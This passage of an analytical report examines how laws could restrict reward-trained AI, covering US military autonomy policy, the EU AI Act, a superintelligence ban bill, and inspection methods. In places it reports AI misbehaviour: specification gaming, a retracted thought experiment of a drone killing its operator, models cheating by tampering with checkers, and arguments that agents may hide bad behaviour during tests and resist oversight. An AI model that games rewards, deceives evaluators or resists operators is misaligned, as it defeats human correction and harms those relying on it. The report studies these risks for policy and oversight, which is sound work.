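Public accounts of the flights focus on safety and tactics and contain very little about the rewards used to train the AI. A bit more is known about the 2020 simulator contest, where Lockheed Martin's team came second. The team later explained in a paper that it had built expert knowledge into its agent through reward shaping, the technique of giving intermediate rewards. That technique went wrong with the Lego-stacking arm.

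Press accounts of the contest noted that the winning agent often fired while flying head-on at its opponent. US training rules restrict such attacks because the aircraft could collide. An agent trained to win simulated duels has no incentive to avoid them unless the reward or the simulator penalizes them. This counts as specification gaming if the designers wanted an agent that a pilot would agree to fly beside, but not if they only wanted one that wins in a simulator.

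A designer could discourage near misses by subtracting points for them in the reward, or forbid them with a separate limit. Suppose a win earns 100 points and a near miss loses 10. The agent will accept a near miss whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A limit that overrides the controls, if it works, prevents the near miss however much it would help the agent win. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the X-62A's good behavior came from its training and how much from its fail-safes.

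### What the American directive restricts

US policy on autonomous weapons is mostly about who selects the target. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two, since they can act alone but a person watches and can intervene.

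The same machine can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which made it semi-autonomous in practice. Retraining the drone with a different method would not change its category.

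The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2016 the US told the United Nations that it had left this phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. The directive comes closest to regulating learning when it requires new tests after machine learning changes how a system operates. This discourages systems that keep learning while in use, but a developer can still train a system with reinforcement learning, freeze it and submit it for testing.

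The directive might not cover a system like Lavender, even if the US military used it. If software ranks the targets, an officer approves one and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, the weapon itself has not selected a target. Just Security warns that definitions focused on the weapon may fit poorly as AI takes over steps before and after the shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

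The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no updated text appears to be public. The memorandum directs agencies to speed up their use of AI and to make sure that systems are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It is also meant to prevent companies from disabling military AI systems or restricting their use, which would make it harder for a developer to impose its own narrow-task rule.

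In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that takes a similar approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

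The draft would also require tests against "adaptive adversaries". Such tests could expose a policy that had learned to exploit a predictable simulated opponent. The office that would run the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

### What governments have agreed

International talks have produced less than American policy has. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are undecided. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate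 on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

These talks have mostly concerned human control over targets and attacks, but one proposal addresses the technology more directly. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That could exclude weapons that keep learning in use, and perhaps many that use neural networks. The ban might allow a frozen reinforcement learning policy if its behavior was predictable enough, but prohibit an opaque supervised classifier.

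China and the US have each made statements about human control, and the written ones are narrower than the spoken ones. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account said only, in general terms, that AI should be "always under human control". Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

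Even the written commitment on nuclear weapons would allow any model, however it was trained, to advise the person who decides. The unwritten commitment is weaker because neither government has a text to hold the other to.

### How little is known about gaming in the field

The most famous example of a military AI gaming its reward was a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes vetoed a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets repeated the story as a test result. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any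 such simulation.

Documented cases from weapons in service are much harder to find. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The shortage of public cases could mean that gaming is rare, that militaries use few systems trained on rewards, or that they keep the failures secret.

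The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would cover a system that scored well in testing but defeated its purpose in the field, if someone recognized the failure. If each entry recorded the training method, officials could compare how often such failures occur in systems trained with and without RL.

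## Can the rule be written so that it means something?

A legislator can write a fairly clear rule about what happens to a model's output, or about whether the model may change while in use. A clear rule about how the model learned is much harder to write, because a developer can often produce nearly the same model with a differently named method. The EU AI Act, the law that comes closest to defining a narrow task, avoids this problem because its test is how much a system affects a decision, regardless of how it was trained.

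### The EU's "narrow procedural task"

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or triaging emergency patients.

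Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from those duties. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meet one of four conditions. The Act's preamble gives examples of each condition.

| Condition | Example from the preamble |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories, or finding duplicate applications |
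| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Polishing the language of a document |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace the human judgment | Checking whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating or indexing the files |

Judging by these examples, "narrow" means something close to "clerical". Suppose an employer receives 500 applications. Software that copies each CV into the same set of columns performs a narrow procedural task. Ranking the CVs from best to worst is also a bounded task, but it probably doesn't count as narrow, because a recruiter will start at the top and may never reach the bottom.

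The Act always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. In EU data protection law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's finances, health, reliability or similar traits. A credit score does this, so a lender can't claim the exemption, however simple its model is. Having a person make the final decision isn't one of the conditions, so a scoring model remains high-risk even if a loan officer considers every score.

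In this respect the Act fits the evidence better than a plain narrow-task mandate, which would have allowed both the mortgage lenders' credit score and the care program's ranking by cost.

Narrow systems have fewer duties under the Act, but a company that meets the high-risk duties may still sell a broad system for a listed use. Article 6(3) also doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so a document sorter trained that way could qualify for the exemption even though a supervised credit model could not. The exemption covers only the listed uses, so an X-ray classifier that needs an outside assessment as a medical device stays high-risk however narrow its task.

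### A purpose written by the seller

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, define what a system is for by its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If those materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will take its purpose to include those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote it.

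This reading makes it harder to pass off a general agent as a bundle of small tasks. For example, an office agent might open attachments, fill in spreadsheets and draft emails. If an employer asks it to read 500 CVs and invite ten people to interview, it is selecting candidates, even though each step looks clerical. A vendor that advertises the agent for any office work would struggle to call it narrow. If the vendor had consistently ruled out recruitment and the employer used the agent for it anyway, the employer could take on the provider's legal duties by changing the agent's intended purpose.

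Purpose is a sensible test for harms that come from how people use a system, but it has very little bearing on specification gaming. The same model, with the same flaws from training, could be exempt or high-risk depending on the purpose stated in its brochure. Providers also make the first assessment themselves, subject to supervision by national authorities.

None of this applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the Act's starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission can also add to or modify the conditions in Article 6(3) by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. A company that plans a product around the phrase "narrow procedural task"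 is therefore relying on wording that could change before anyone enforces it.

### Defining the planner

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues come closest to regulating optimization itself. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favor those it predicts will better serve a given goal over a long period.

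They argue that if people can withhold an agent's reward, the agent can expect a higher total reward by preventing them from doing so, and a capable enough agent may find a way. They also argue that testing can't rule this out, because an agent that recognizes a test can behave well until its release, and a test realistic enough to give it a chance of escaping control would itself be dangerous. They conclude that the law should stop developers from building such agents.

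One strength of the definition is that it describes what the algorithm does, so a developer can't avoid it by renaming the training method. It covers offline RL and the model predictive control that refineries have used for decades. Because it is so broad, the capability threshold determines almost entirely which systems the proposal restricts. A refinery controller and an insulin policy both choose plans by their long-run results, but neither is close to being able to outwit its operators, so the proposal would not restrict them. For the same reason, it would do nothing about a discharge policy that keeps patients in bed.

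"Long" is hard to pin down as well. A legislator might try to cap the discount factor, the setting that determines how much later rewards count. A policy that acts every hour with a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 hours. If the developer makes it act once a day instead, the equivalent factor is

$$0.99^{24}\approx 0.79$$

and the horizon is still between four and five days. A cap of 0.9 would bar the hourly policy and allow the daily one, so the rule would have to set a limit in hours or days.

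### Counting actions or measuring agency

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) writes that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific test of dangerous capability, the resources used in training. Osogami thinks this test misses too much, because modern agents get much of their ability from computation they do while working, which regulators would find hard to count. Agents can also store results for later use, and several copies can work on the same problem in parallel.

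Osogami would instead limit how many actions agents take without human involvement, "regardless of how they are developed". Osogami reasons that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, and that a short combination is not much riskier than its parts, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe. In the simplest version, the limit rises one action at a time. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, the regulator can allow 100.

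Counting actions is attractive because an inspector can do it without knowing the reward or observing the agent's surroundings. But it works badly in hospitals and plants. One insulin dose can kill, so single actions can't be assumed harmless. Google's cooling system, by contrast, acted every five minutes, so it would exceed a thousand actions in three and a half days with little danger to anyone. It is also unclear whether a classifier that clears 10,000 X-rays by itself performs one sequence of 10,000 actions or 10,000 sequences of one action. And if a human check restarts the count, the rule needs to define a proper check, or a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case could restart it indefinitely.

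Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring the agent's disposition instead. They divide agency into three traits: preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (going ahead without asking people) and goal persistence (continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles). They suggest estimating each trait with a probe, a simple formula that reads the language model's internal numbers, and then shifting those numbers while the model runs:

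$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the set of internal numbers at one layer of the model, $v$ is the direction associated with the trait, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. A controller adjusts $\alpha$ until a second probe gives the desired reading. Regulators could then set a maximum reading for each sector, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

No regulator could adopt this soon, because Boddy and Joseph haven't yet shown that the controls work. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low rigidity and low independence but high goal persistence, for reliability. But persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is an operator trying to stop the agent rather than a broken sensor, and a limit on average persistence wouldn't separate the two cases. The method also applies only to language models, which leaves out most of the dosing, trading and cooling systems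 that a mandate would target.

### A bill that lists dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes the opposite approach to a narrow-task mandate. It lists abilities that no system may have and leaves other tasks largely unrestricted.

The bill's central definition changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence partly as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under the bill as introduced, the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equals people at many tasks could meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions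 also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The list of "precursor" traits would affect developers sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six, and a system with even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

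Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack computers and automate research. That is a fair reading of the text, though some supporters may see this as the bill's purpose. Read literally, the ban on systems that modify their own functions might also cover much simpler software, such as a referral classifier that retrains itself every night. That is probably unintended, since Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

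A separate part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new federal department has set rules. Few specialized hospital models would come near that threshold, but general language models do. Osogami gives an estimate of about $4\times10^{25}$ for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Work on an X-ray classifier could therefore continue, while work on a two-word loan adviser built on a leading language model might have to pause.

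The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. Even that would need new wording, because the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and, as Reason points out, never defines it.

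### Four systems that test the wording

A narrow-task mandate could restrict training, outputs, decision authority or learning in use. Four invented systems show how much depends on the exact words.

The first is a frozen, supervised tumor classifier. It scores each scan, and hospital software orders a biopsy whenever the score exceeds 0.8. A rule about the model's outputs would permit this arrangement, because the model only produces a number. The same rule would bar the arrangement if it covered the whole system, including the code that turns a score into an order. Freezing the model would not stop the hospital from lowering the cutoff to 0.5 and sending many more people for biopsies, unless the rule also froze the cutoff.

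Second, a lender uses a general-purpose language model to read loan applications and lets it answer only "approve" or "refuse". A loan officer reviews each answer. The lender did no RL, but the company that built the model did. That earlier training may matter, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after RL. But counting it would bar most leading language models from every regulated use, including translating a patient's letter. Legislators should make that choice openly rather than leave it to a definition of "trained".

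The third system ranks referrals for a clinic and retrains every week on the results of its own rankings. Suppose 50 patients a week come from each of two towns, A and B, and 20% of each group have arthritis. The clinic can see 60 of these 100 patients. The first ranking happens to favor town A slightly, and within each town it orders patients no better than chance. If the doctors don't see a patient, the clinic's database records that patient as having no arthritis.

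| Week | Patients seen from A | Patients seen from B | Recorded arthritis rate in A | Recorded arthritis rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 14% | 10% |
| 2, after retraining | 50 | 10 | 20% | 4% |

After one week of records, the retrained model puts everyone from town A first, and later records seem to confirm that ranking. Every training run is ordinary supervised learning. A rule requiring frozen models would stop this only if it prevented the clinic from calling each week's version a new frozen model. Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses the fault more directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

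The fourth system is a model trained by supervised learning to imitate high-reward behavior. For example, a developer could score 1,000 old hospital stays with the earlier discharge reward, which gives a point for every stable hour, and train a model to copy the hourly decisions in the 100 highest-scoring stays. If all the patients were stable throughout, those are the 100 longest stays. The model learns to delay discharge, much as an RL policy would, although the developer used only supervised learning.

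The resemblance goes deeper than the result. A basic RL method called the policy gradient adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose the model makes one decision per case, and the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The failures then contribute nothing. What remains is, apart from a scale factor, the adjustment that supervised learning would make to reproduce the successful actions. If a developer lets a model act, keeps the successes, trains on them and repeats, the arithmetic is the same whichever name the developer gives it. A single round of copying from old records is tamer, because all the examples are things that people once did.

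Here is how the four rules apply, assuming that a person genuinely reviews the output of every system except the tumor classifier.

| System | Rule: supervised training only | Rule: labels and orderings only | Rule: a person decides | Rule: frozen in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor classifier that orders biopsies | permits | bars only if the rule covers the surrounding software | bars | permits |
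| Language model that answers "approve" or "refuse" | bars only if earlier RL counts | permits | permits | permits |
| Ranker that retrains weekly on its own results | permits | permits | permits | bars, unless each version counts as new |
| Discharge model that copies high-reward stays | permits | permits | permits | permits |

So the discharge model passes all four rules even though it has the fault that a ban on RL is supposed to prevent. Tightening the output rule wouldn't help much. A legislator could bar labels that prescribe an action, such as "approve", "refuse", "stay" and "go home", and allow only labels that describe a person. Vendors could then replace "approve" with "likely to repay" and "go home" with "ready for discharge", and the staff would act as before.

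### Wording that follows the score

A better training rule would depend on whether a score shaped the examples, whatever the method is called. It might read, "No developer may train the system on actions that were selected, weighted or generated using a measure of their results." That would cover conventional RL, offline RL and the discharge model. It would not cover an X-ray classifier trained on radiologists' labels. Nor would it cover a model that predicts survival, because predicting a result is different from favoring the actions that led to it.

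The wording still fits some cases poorly. A surgeon who trains a model on videos of successful operations is selecting actions by their results, and few people would want to forbid that. A hospital that keeps whichever discharge classifier had the best yearly figures can reward steering, even when every classifier is supervised. But a rule against choosing classifiers by their results might also stop the hospital from withdrawing one whose patients were dying.

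EASA avoided the problem of definition by listing the techniques its guidance covered and adding more later. A list is easy to read, but it encourages the relabeling that lets the discharge model pass.

A disclosure rule could work with a less precise definition than a ban would need. The law could require developers to report every stage at which a measure of results influenced training, including stages that another company carried out, and let the sector's regulator decide which ones matter for a given use. The surgeon's videos would then take one line in a form, while the regulator would look more closely at the discharge model's reward. Such a rule would be useful only if the regulator could tell when a developer had left something out.

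## Can anyone check that a system complies?

An inspector can check two of the four possible restrictions, those on outputs and on learning in use, mostly by examining the installed system. Checking the third, on how the developer trained the model, requires the developer's records. Checking the fourth, on who really decides, requires someone to watch the staff at work. A system can pass all of these checks and still have a badly chosen label or reward.

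### Outputs and frozen weights

A rule on outputs is the easiest to enforce because ordinary software can do it. If a triage model may answer only "urgent" or "routine", a few lines of code can reject everything else, and an inspector can read that code and run thousands of test cases through it. The inspector also has to check what other software does with the output. The tumor classifier that triggered biopsies produced only a number, and testing the model alone would have missed the hospital software that ordered them.

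For a frozen model, the inspector can compare cryptographic fingerprints. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and changing a single weight in practice changes the string. The regulator stores the fingerprint at approval, and the inspector recomputes it from the hospital's copy. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital has no copy, so the inspector needs access to those servers or has to trust the supplier.

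A fingerprint is useful only if it is taken from the right file. Developers often convert a trained model before installing it, for instance by removing unused connections, so the installed file won't match the one they first tested. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on aircraft, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want evidence that the converted model still performs as required.

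Identical files can also give slightly different answers on different machines, because computers round numbers in different ways. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks. The organizers had to fix the software versions to make results near a decision boundary reproducible.

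A more serious problem is that some models can learn without changing their weights. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the best action from the current situation and a record of earlier attempts at the same task. On new tasks, it explored when it could gather its own experience and acted cautiously when it had only old records, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do either. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies a transformer whose estimates of future reward become more accurate as it reads more experience, while its weights stay fixed.

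A dosing assistant built this way could pass both a supervised-only rule and a frozen-model rule while learning by trial and error on each patient. To catch it, an inspector could submit the same case before and after a series of others and see whether the answer changes. The inspector would also need to know what the system stores between cases and when it deletes that data.

### Training records

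No one can reliably tell from a finished model's file how its developer trained it, though there are clues. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

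This difference might work as a test, but the researchers attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model would already have produced. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers also left most weights unchanged. This partly helps a regulator, because the test would also flag that kind of fine-tuning, which is RL under another name and which a ban on RL by name would miss. But the test requires a copy of the model from before the training stage being checked, which the developer may not have published. A developer could presumably also hide the pattern with a later round of ordinary supervised training.

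Other tests look only at a model's answers. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning becomes less varied on problems used to train it through RL with automatically checked answers. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tests whether developers used private documents in RL. On each of two datasets, it trained 100 models, half of them with private documents in RL. The test caught 60% to 67% of those models and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

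Suppose a regulator ran the better version on 1,000 models, of which 100 broke the rule. It would flag 67 violators and about 90 models that complied, so most of the accused developers would be innocent. The test can help the regulator choose whom to audit, but it can't replace the audit. Both tests also check only for particular training data, not whether the developer used RL at all.

That leaves an inspector to rely on records, which would need to show where each set of examples came from, who or what supplied the labels, and at which stages a measure of results influenced training. The supplier of the base model often has some of this information. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a purchased language model can truthfully report that it used only supervised learning while knowing nothing about the RL that came before.

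The records also have to cover the supervised data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) set arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the puzzle or the program that checked the answer. They collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, of which about 1.2% had passed by cheating.

Models fine-tuned on these o4-mini answers almost never cheated at first. After RL, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of puzzles, although it had not learned to cheat when trained with RL without the o4-mini answers. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat. An inspector who tested Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning but before RL would have found almost nothing wrong. A record showing that another model wrote the examples and that an automatic check selected them would have been a better warning.

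### Does the person really decide?

The software contains the least evidence about who actually makes the decisions. Its output may be labeled a recommendation even if staff accept it nearly every time, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly did after about 20 seconds. An inspector can at least use the Utah draft's definition of meaningful review to decide what to look for, such as whether the clinician examined each case and had enough time to do it.

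Computer logs can show how long a clinician spent on a review and whether they opened the patient's file. The agreement rate is harder to interpret, because it can be almost the same for a careful clinician and one who approves everything. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A clinician who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time, and a careful one who catches 15 of the errors agrees 98.5% of the time.

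The hospital could tell them apart by slipping in 50 deliberately wrong recommendations. The careful clinician would catch about 37 and the other would catch none. The hospital would have to intercept every planted error before it reached a patient. It should also avoid announcing the test, because people review more carefully when they know someone is watching.

### A supervised network that looks ahead

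Complete and honest training records would still be weak evidence of what a network computes. The clearest demonstration comes from chess.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used only the network, which receives one position and picks a move in a single pass. The network was trained with supervised learning to match the results of an earlier model's searches.

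The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents future moves or only recognizes promising patterns. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. The best line in each puzzle was at least three moves long, counting the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

In one experiment, the researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run. Doing this for the square where the third move would land lowered the probability the network gave to the correct first move, by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square where the position was changed, the most sensitive one had an effect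 equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, was enough to cut a 50% preference for the right move to 18% or less. A simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

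*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found fainter traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, and signs that the network considers alternative lines. The look-ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

So supervised learning can produce a network that plans, at least when its examples come from a planner, but this doesn't show that supervised models generally plan. Chess favors looking ahead, and the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require it. An X-ray classifier that copies radiologists' labels has no sequence of moves to consider. Representing future moves within one answer is also different from steering events over many answers to collect a reward. For a legislator, the case mainly supports wording that traces the score behind a system's training, because this network's training examples came from a search for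 winning moves. A rule that banned only RL by name might have allowed it.

An inspector who found look-ahead inside a model couldn't predict its behavior with confidence. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which the same chess network favored the right move at an intermediate stage and then chose another. Its look-ahead was working normally, but the final layers biased the choice toward safer-looking moves. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

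### Evidence for a supervised part and for an RL part

Aerospace and robotics researchers have proposed fuller evidence than a training label. Agogino and colleagues list evidence for networks that learn from labeled data before installation and then stay fixed, which excludes RL. Their list supports the kind of learning assurance EASA asks for. Developers first define the conditions in which the component must work and derive its requirements from the aircraft's needs. They then show that the data cover those conditions, that the labels are right (an image region marked as a runway does contain one) and that the test data stayed separate from training. They also justify their performance measure, explain how the surrounding system handles inputs the network wasn't built for, and verify the result at each step up to installation.

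The list doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a function of a given importance. It also has an acknowledged gap for cameras, because an engineer can trace a requirement to an input such as airspeed or altitude, but not to the pixels of an image.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, a method with six stages: setting the system's safety requirements, translating them for the learned part, planning the data and tests, training, verification and deployment. Because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labeled examples, the third stage produces a training plan and two test plans. The developers have one test plan, and a separate team writes the other and keeps it from them until the model is finished. The developers must also record the reward function.

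The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. Its reward increases as it gets closer to the goal.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
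| Average steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | no more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so the method requires the developers to revise their plans. The 57.6% result could be bad luck, since 250 trials give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The time in unsafe zones is a clearer failure. Even the passes on that requirement are doubtful, because the limit applies to every mission and the tests report averages. Many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even where the average was 15.5.

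The example also shows why someone should read the reward function. The published formula subtracts a cost that is already negative, so taken literally, it rewards the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, since the text calls the cost a penalty and the trained vehicle seldom crashed. The same slip in real code would be a serious flaw, and a reviewer given only the trained model might never find its cause.

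| | Supervised aircraft part | RL part under AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must justify | Data and labels | Training plan, simulator and reward |
| What testers compare with the requirements | Answers to separate labeled cases | Outcomes of whole missions |
| What a good result establishes | The network is accurate enough on cases like those tested | The policy meets its requirements in missions like those tested |
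| What can still be wrong | The label or the stated conditions | The requirements or the simulator |

AMLAS-RL can help detect specification gaming because the verifiers judge missions by requirements written separately from the reward. A policy that collected reward without reaching the goal would fail. The NASA list offers a similar safeguard only if someone questions the label when validating the requirements.

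### What a proof can cover

Tests sample a model's behavior. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a chosen region. For a network $f$, a region of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the verifier tries to prove

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

or to find an input that breaks the rule.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard example. A research variant of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, replaces the large table of advisories with 45 small neural networks. One property to check is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check.

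The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. For the largest, an image classifier, the task was to prove that small changes to some or all of the pixels can't alter its answer. The language tasks used much smaller networks. One was a two-layer network that sorts sentences sent to a medical chatbot, after a separate language model has turned each sentence into numbers. A proof about the sorter doesn't cover that language model or the chatbot.

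Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use. Verifiers can have bugs too, so the contest includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. It gives 10 points for a correct result and takes away 150 for a wrong one.

Proofs about a controller need a description of the world it acts in. For one drone controller in the contest, that description was a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. Such a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the network is accurate. AMLAS-RL's verifiers similarly checked a simplified model of the vehicle, with probabilities estimated from 5,000 trials.

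A proof of this kind can't establish that the label or reward was the right one, because a person has to supply the property to be proved. A verifier could correctly prove that the care-management score always rises with a patient's past spending, and the score would still favor patients who had found it easier to get care. In the vehicle example, the published property accidentally requires a *collision* in at least 60% of missions, because the codes for collision and arrival are swapped. This is probably another misprint, since the reported results fit the intended property, but a verifier given the printed version would have checked it just as rigorously.

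### Changes after approval

Agogino and colleagues treat a retrained network as a new static model that replaces the old one. Read strictly, this means the clinic's referral ranker, which is retrained weekly, would need 52 sets of evidence a year. A regulator could instead approve the retraining procedure and its tests in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans. The inspector would then check that each new fingerprint has a matching set of test results.

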